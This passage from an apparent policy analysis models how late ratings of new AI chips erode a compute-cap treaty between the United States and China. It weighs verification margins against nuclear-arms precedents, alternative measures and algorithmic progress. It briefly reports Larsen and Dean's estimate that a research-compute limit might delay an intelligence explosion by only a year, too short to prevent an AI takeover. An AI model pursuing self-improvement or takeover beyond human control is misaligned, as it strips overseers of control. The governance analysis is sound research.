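Suppose provisional ratings miss the final ones by a fraction d, all in the same direction, and the parties tolerate an error of m in a country's total. After a lag of L months, the unrated share of the stock is s × (1 − 2^(−L/D)), as before, where D is the stock's doubling time and s is the share of new chip types in what owners add. The deadline follows in three steps:

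1. Multiplying the unrated share by d gives the error in the total, s × d × (1 − 2^(−L/D)).
2. The lag becomes too long when this error reaches m, so 1 − 2^(−L/D) = m / (s × d).
3. Solving for L gives the longest tolerable lag.

longest tolerable lag = −D × log2(1 − m / (s × d))

If a chip stock doubles every nine months, new types make up half of additions, and provisional ratings are 20% off, the error in the total can never exceed 10% (0.5 × 0.2). The error reaches 5% when ratings are one doubling late, so the tolerable lag for a 5% error is nine months. If unrated chips count as zero, their ratings are 100% off and the tolerable lag drops to 1.4 months, or about six weeks.

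When s × d is below m, the limit binds however late the final ratings are, because even chips that never got one could not push the total outside the margin. With the numbers above, this is the case whenever provisional ratings are less than 10% off.

For Rubin and the 960DT, a 12-month procedure that began at announcement would meet the nine-month deadline, but an 18-month one would miss it. If unrated chips counted as zero, even a two-month procedure starting at first use would be too slow.

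The six-week figure is somewhat pessimistic because new chips sell slowly at first. If a new chip sold as Blackwell did early on, the uncounted share would pass 5% after about two and a half months, or sooner if the treaty led buyers to choose uncounted chips.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the nine-month case and makes each input twice as bad, then twice as good.

| Input | Starting value | Twice as bad | Tolerable lag (months) | Twice as good | Tolerable lag (months) |
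|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in provisional ratings (d) | 20% | 40% | 3.7 | 10% | no limit |
| Tolerated error in the total (m) | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7 | 10% | no limit |
| New types' share of additions (s) | 0.5 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | no limit |
| Doubling time (D) | 9 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 18 months | 18 |

The first three inputs have identical effects because the formula uses only the ratio m / (s × d). In practice, the inputs vary by very different amounts. Estimates of D run from seven to nine months, which moves the deadline by two months. Raising s from 0.4 to 0.75 shortens it from about 13 months to 5.

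The error in provisional ratings is the input with the widest range. If every provisional rating were 11% off, like the Blackwell B200's, the final ratings could wait about 30 months. At 18%, the Atlas 350's error, they could wait 10.5 months, and at 43%, the error from misreading Rubin's sparse speed as dense, less than 3.5 months. A treaty could also improve this input more easily than the others, by making chipmakers declare their chips' speeds.

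The direction of the error also matters. A default rating of four times that of the maker's fastest earlier chip would count the 960DT at 3.1 times its proper rating, and a total with such errors would be 5% too high in under three weeks. The limit would then be too tight for the chip's owner, who would complain, but the rival government would have no reason to complain.

The formula leaves out replacements, so it would allow any lag for a frozen stock. If owners replaced a quarter of their computing power with unrated types each year, a 20% error in counting those chips would shift the total by 5% in a year (0.25 × 0.2). If the chips counted as zero, the total would shift by 5% in about ten weeks.

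### How large an error to allow

American officials argued over a similar margin for nuclear missiles. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, defended the SALT II treaty in 1979 with a standard he called adequate verification. It required the United States to detect only evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, and early enough to respond. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and demanded "effective" verification, but in 1988 its adviser Paul Nitze defined that in much the same way, as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should be able to spot patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger.

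For chips, Brown's test means asking what the uncounted computing power could do before anyone corrected the total. China has roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents, about 10% of the world's stock, so a 5% error would leave 225,000 uncounted. Most of the Claude models that the American company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The uncounted chips could perform 10^26 operations in about five days at full speed in FP16, or in about two weeks at 40% of full speed.

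If the parties wanted the uncounted computing power to be too small for even one such run a year, they could tolerate an error of only about 3,200 H100-equivalents, or 0.07% of China's total. No inspectorate could count that precisely. If provisional ratings were 20% off, the final ratings would be due within three days.

Nuclear inspectors have long faced the problem that a small measurement error can hide enough material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough to make one. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about eight tonnes a year, so a 1% measurement error would come to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore uses cameras, seals and continuous inspection as well as bookkeeping. To prevent any single training run, a chip treaty would similarly have to rely on monitoring what chips do.

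A cap on national totals can serve the more modest purpose of keeping either country from gaining a decisive lead in total computing power. A margin of 5% seems defensible if the two caps are similar. It would be hard to defend if the treaty froze stocks at today's levels, because 5% of the American total is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of China's total. Beijing would want the margin set at the same number of H100-equivalents for both sides.

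The margin also has to cover errors other than late ratings, above all missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments with inspectors would trace more chips than researchers using public sources. But if uncertainty about the number of chips used up four points of a 5% margin, only one point would remain for ratings, and the tolerable lag at d = 20% would fall from nine months to six weeks.

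The best guess at how accurate auditors could be comes from a related problem, checking how AI companies divide their computing power between research, customers and other uses. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish this division. They argue that a basic audit would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even against companies trying hard to mislead. Classifying workloads is harder than multiplying chips by ratings, so a 5% margin for a treaty total is demanding but plausible, though 1% is probably unrealistic.

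### Redesigned chips and rival totals

Nvidia redesigned its chips around export rules much faster than Washington revised the rules. Under a cap on total computing power, this gap in speed would matter only if the rating left out some of a chip's usefulness. The tolerable-lag formula still applies in that case, with d as the share left out.

The H20 is the clearest case, with 15% of the H100's rating but about 120% of its memory speed. If memory speed alone decided how fast a chip runs trained models, the rating would understate the H20's value for that purpose by 87%. If chips like it made up half of additions, the parties would have about seven weeks to change the measure before the error in the total passed 5%, whereas the American government took 74 weeks.

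A broader measure would help. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an Epoch AI index that compares chips for running models by their memory and the links between them as well as their FLOP/s. A treaty could keep a separate total on such an index. But memory and links changed more than other specifications between announcement and sale, so provisional ratings would be less accurate on the index than on TPP, and final ratings would be due sooner.

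Governments can stop trusting the official total even when it is accurate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and each estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. The American method relied on tests in Nevada, where the rock weakens the waves more than it does at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Its estimates for Soviet tests were therefore too high, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations, over the objections of many seismologists. The dispute eased after 1988, when each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty took effect in 1990.

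Parties to a chip treaty could have the same quarrel over a conversion rule. American officials might decide that Ascend chips deserve higher ratings because of their memory, keep a private total for China, and base their own purchases on it. The official limit would then still exist but influence nobody. One practical warning sign would be that a government's own estimate differs from the official total by more than the margin for two reports in a row. For this to work, each government would have to disclose its estimate, perhaps confidentially to the treaty body.

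Publishing the arithmetic would make such gaps easier to settle. Dean and Larsen want each company's report to include its ratios for converting chips into a common unit, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. They suggest publishing every two weeks. If a treaty body did the same, a government that disagreed could at least show which rating it disputed, and the two sides could test that chip together.

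### Margins, chip families and backstops

The simplest way to tolerate a longer lag is to widen the margin. With a 10% margin, provisional ratings that were 20% off could stay in force forever. But to keep the true total under 1 million H100-equivalents, the parties would have to set the official limit at about 909,000, compared with 952,000 for a 5% margin. A dishonest party would also use the whole margin. James Baker's standard suggests a remedy, which is to look for a pattern of low ratings. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the true value, and if high and low are equally likely, five provisional ratings in a row would all be too low only one time in 32. With five to ten new ratings a year for each country, inspectors would notice a pattern within about a year.

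Rating whole chip families would reduce s, because a new version would inherit a rating on its first day. If this halved s to 0.25, errors of 20% in the remaining provisional ratings would never exceed a 5% margin. However, the family rating would be permanently wrong for most versions. If the parties rated every Ascend 950 at 8,752, the figure for the fastest version, they would overcount the 32-core chips by 13% and the Atlas 350 by 29%.

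Governments have accepted larger errors than that when they agreed to them beforehand. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Both sides knew the count was wrong, and neither could use it to surprise the other. The same approach would work for a chip family as long as a maker couldn't add a much faster version under the old rating, so the treaty should cap how far a new chip in the family may exceed that rating.

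Parties could also limit one of three things that need no chip rating: the electrical power available to data centers, the output of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor), or the output of silicon wafers. All three are easier to count than computing power, but each unit provides more computing power as chips improve. The table compares the H100 with Rubin, which arrived almost four years later. It uses the chips' own power limits, including the higher limit reported for Rubin, and assumes that a wafer yields about 60 H100s or 30 Rubins, ignoring defects.

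| Measure | H100-equivalents per unit, H100 | H100-equivalents per unit, Rubin | Growth by TPP | Growth by FP16 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip power (kilowatt) | 1.4 | 3.8 to 4.9 | 2.7 to 3.4 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Memory (terabyte) | 12.5 | 31 | 2.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Wafers (one wafer) | about 60 | about 265 | 4.4 times | 2 times |

A power limit set when the H100 was new would thus have let owners of Rubins hold around three times as much computing power, measured in TPP, as owners of H100s. The limit would have loosened by 30% to 38% a year. The parties could compensate by lowering it each year. This adjustment is also a kind of rating, but it requires only one number a year for the whole stock instead of 11 to 20.

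A limit on electrical power also favors whoever has the more efficient chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system used about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's Blackwell rack. If both sides had the same limit in megawatts, China would therefore get less than half as much computing power, and Beijing would presumably ask for a larger allowance.

Efficiency gains also make power less useful for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site filled with Rubins would hold around 30,000 H100-equivalents. Power is more useful at declared sites, where Baker and colleagues propose using meters to check that the computing a data center reports matches what its electricity use implies. They list several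 problems to solve first, including how to predict the power a given workload should draw.

Memory lost the least value as a measure, and a treaty body could monitor its production in a few places. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory for most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this concentration makes production monitoring feasible. But Huawei uses its own memory in the 950PR and has SMIC make its processors, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

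Memory would make a poor interim rating. At one H100-equivalent per 80 gigabytes, a Rubin would count as 3.6, which is 59% too low, and an Atlas 350 as 1.4, which is more than three times too high. Memory works better as a second limit that applies whether or not the ratings are ready, which is how the MIRI draft uses it for clusters. Wafer counts are available early, because wafers spend months in the factory before anyone can switch on a chip.

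### Algorithms that need less computing power

Even with perfect ratings, a limit on computing power would weaken if developers kept finding ways to do more with the same chips. The best recent evidence for this comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies pace themselves with shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training.

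机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, reports that Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities over the past few years. He added that a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. That number is the threshold in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, and Anthropic has been asking since June for a limit ten times lower.

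Rating errors look small next to algorithmic progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A 5% undercount would then equal about 16 days of progress. Counting all unrated chips as zero for 18 months would leave out 38% of the stock, which equals about five months of progress. If a cap stayed at the same number for two years, it would by then allow abilities that had once taken nine times as much computing power.

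backslashN's Shortform (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figures really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power, because small unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, and the strongest may have used more computing. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods make training about three times as efficient, so a model of that level would still need 10^26 operations and its successors more. These numbers are guesses, but the next abilities could still require a lot of computing even if existing ones now require less.

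Kaplan's figures describe single training runs, while a national cap would limit everything a country's chips do. According to 机器之心, Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use it. Developers find better algorithms partly by running many experiments, so a cap on total computing would slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective.

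Spending supports this, though not conclusively. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that went on serving customers. In a blog post presenting their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting research on more capable AI to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think the delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to build something more durable.

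Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithmic methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A treaty that kept runs small would deny its opponents some of those gains. But Davidson expects the effect on self-improving AI to be small, given how companies probably measure progress, so drafters should not count on it.

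Switching from chips to a direct measure of models would bring new difficulties. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, recounts Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should have made it the stronger model, but it scored 137 on an index of abilities and o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that developers could very easily make their loss look worse, and benchmark ratings of chips have the same weakness under a treaty. Kaplan would rather combine several tests of finished models, with independent evaluators working inside the companies. Washington and Beijing would find that far more intrusive than counting each other's chips.

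Scher and colleagues accept that training at their limits will yield steadily more capable models. Their draft therefore restricts research on better algorithms, though inspectors would find that research much harder to verify than chips. A treaty without research restrictions would have to lower its cap regularly. Late ratings would then matter more, because owners would switch off their oldest chips first and the newer, unrated chips would make up a larger share of the total. If 30% of a country's stock were unrated and its owners had to halve the total, the unrated chips could make up 60% of what remained. If their provisional ratings were 20% off, the total would be off by 12%, compared with 6% before the cut.

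Better algorithms would also make hidden chips more dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that computing power without effective monitoring can be used to get around almost any limit on AI research inputs. A secret site of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could perform 10^26 operations in four months at full speed. Issuing ratings faster would not help, because the treaty body would not know to count those chips.
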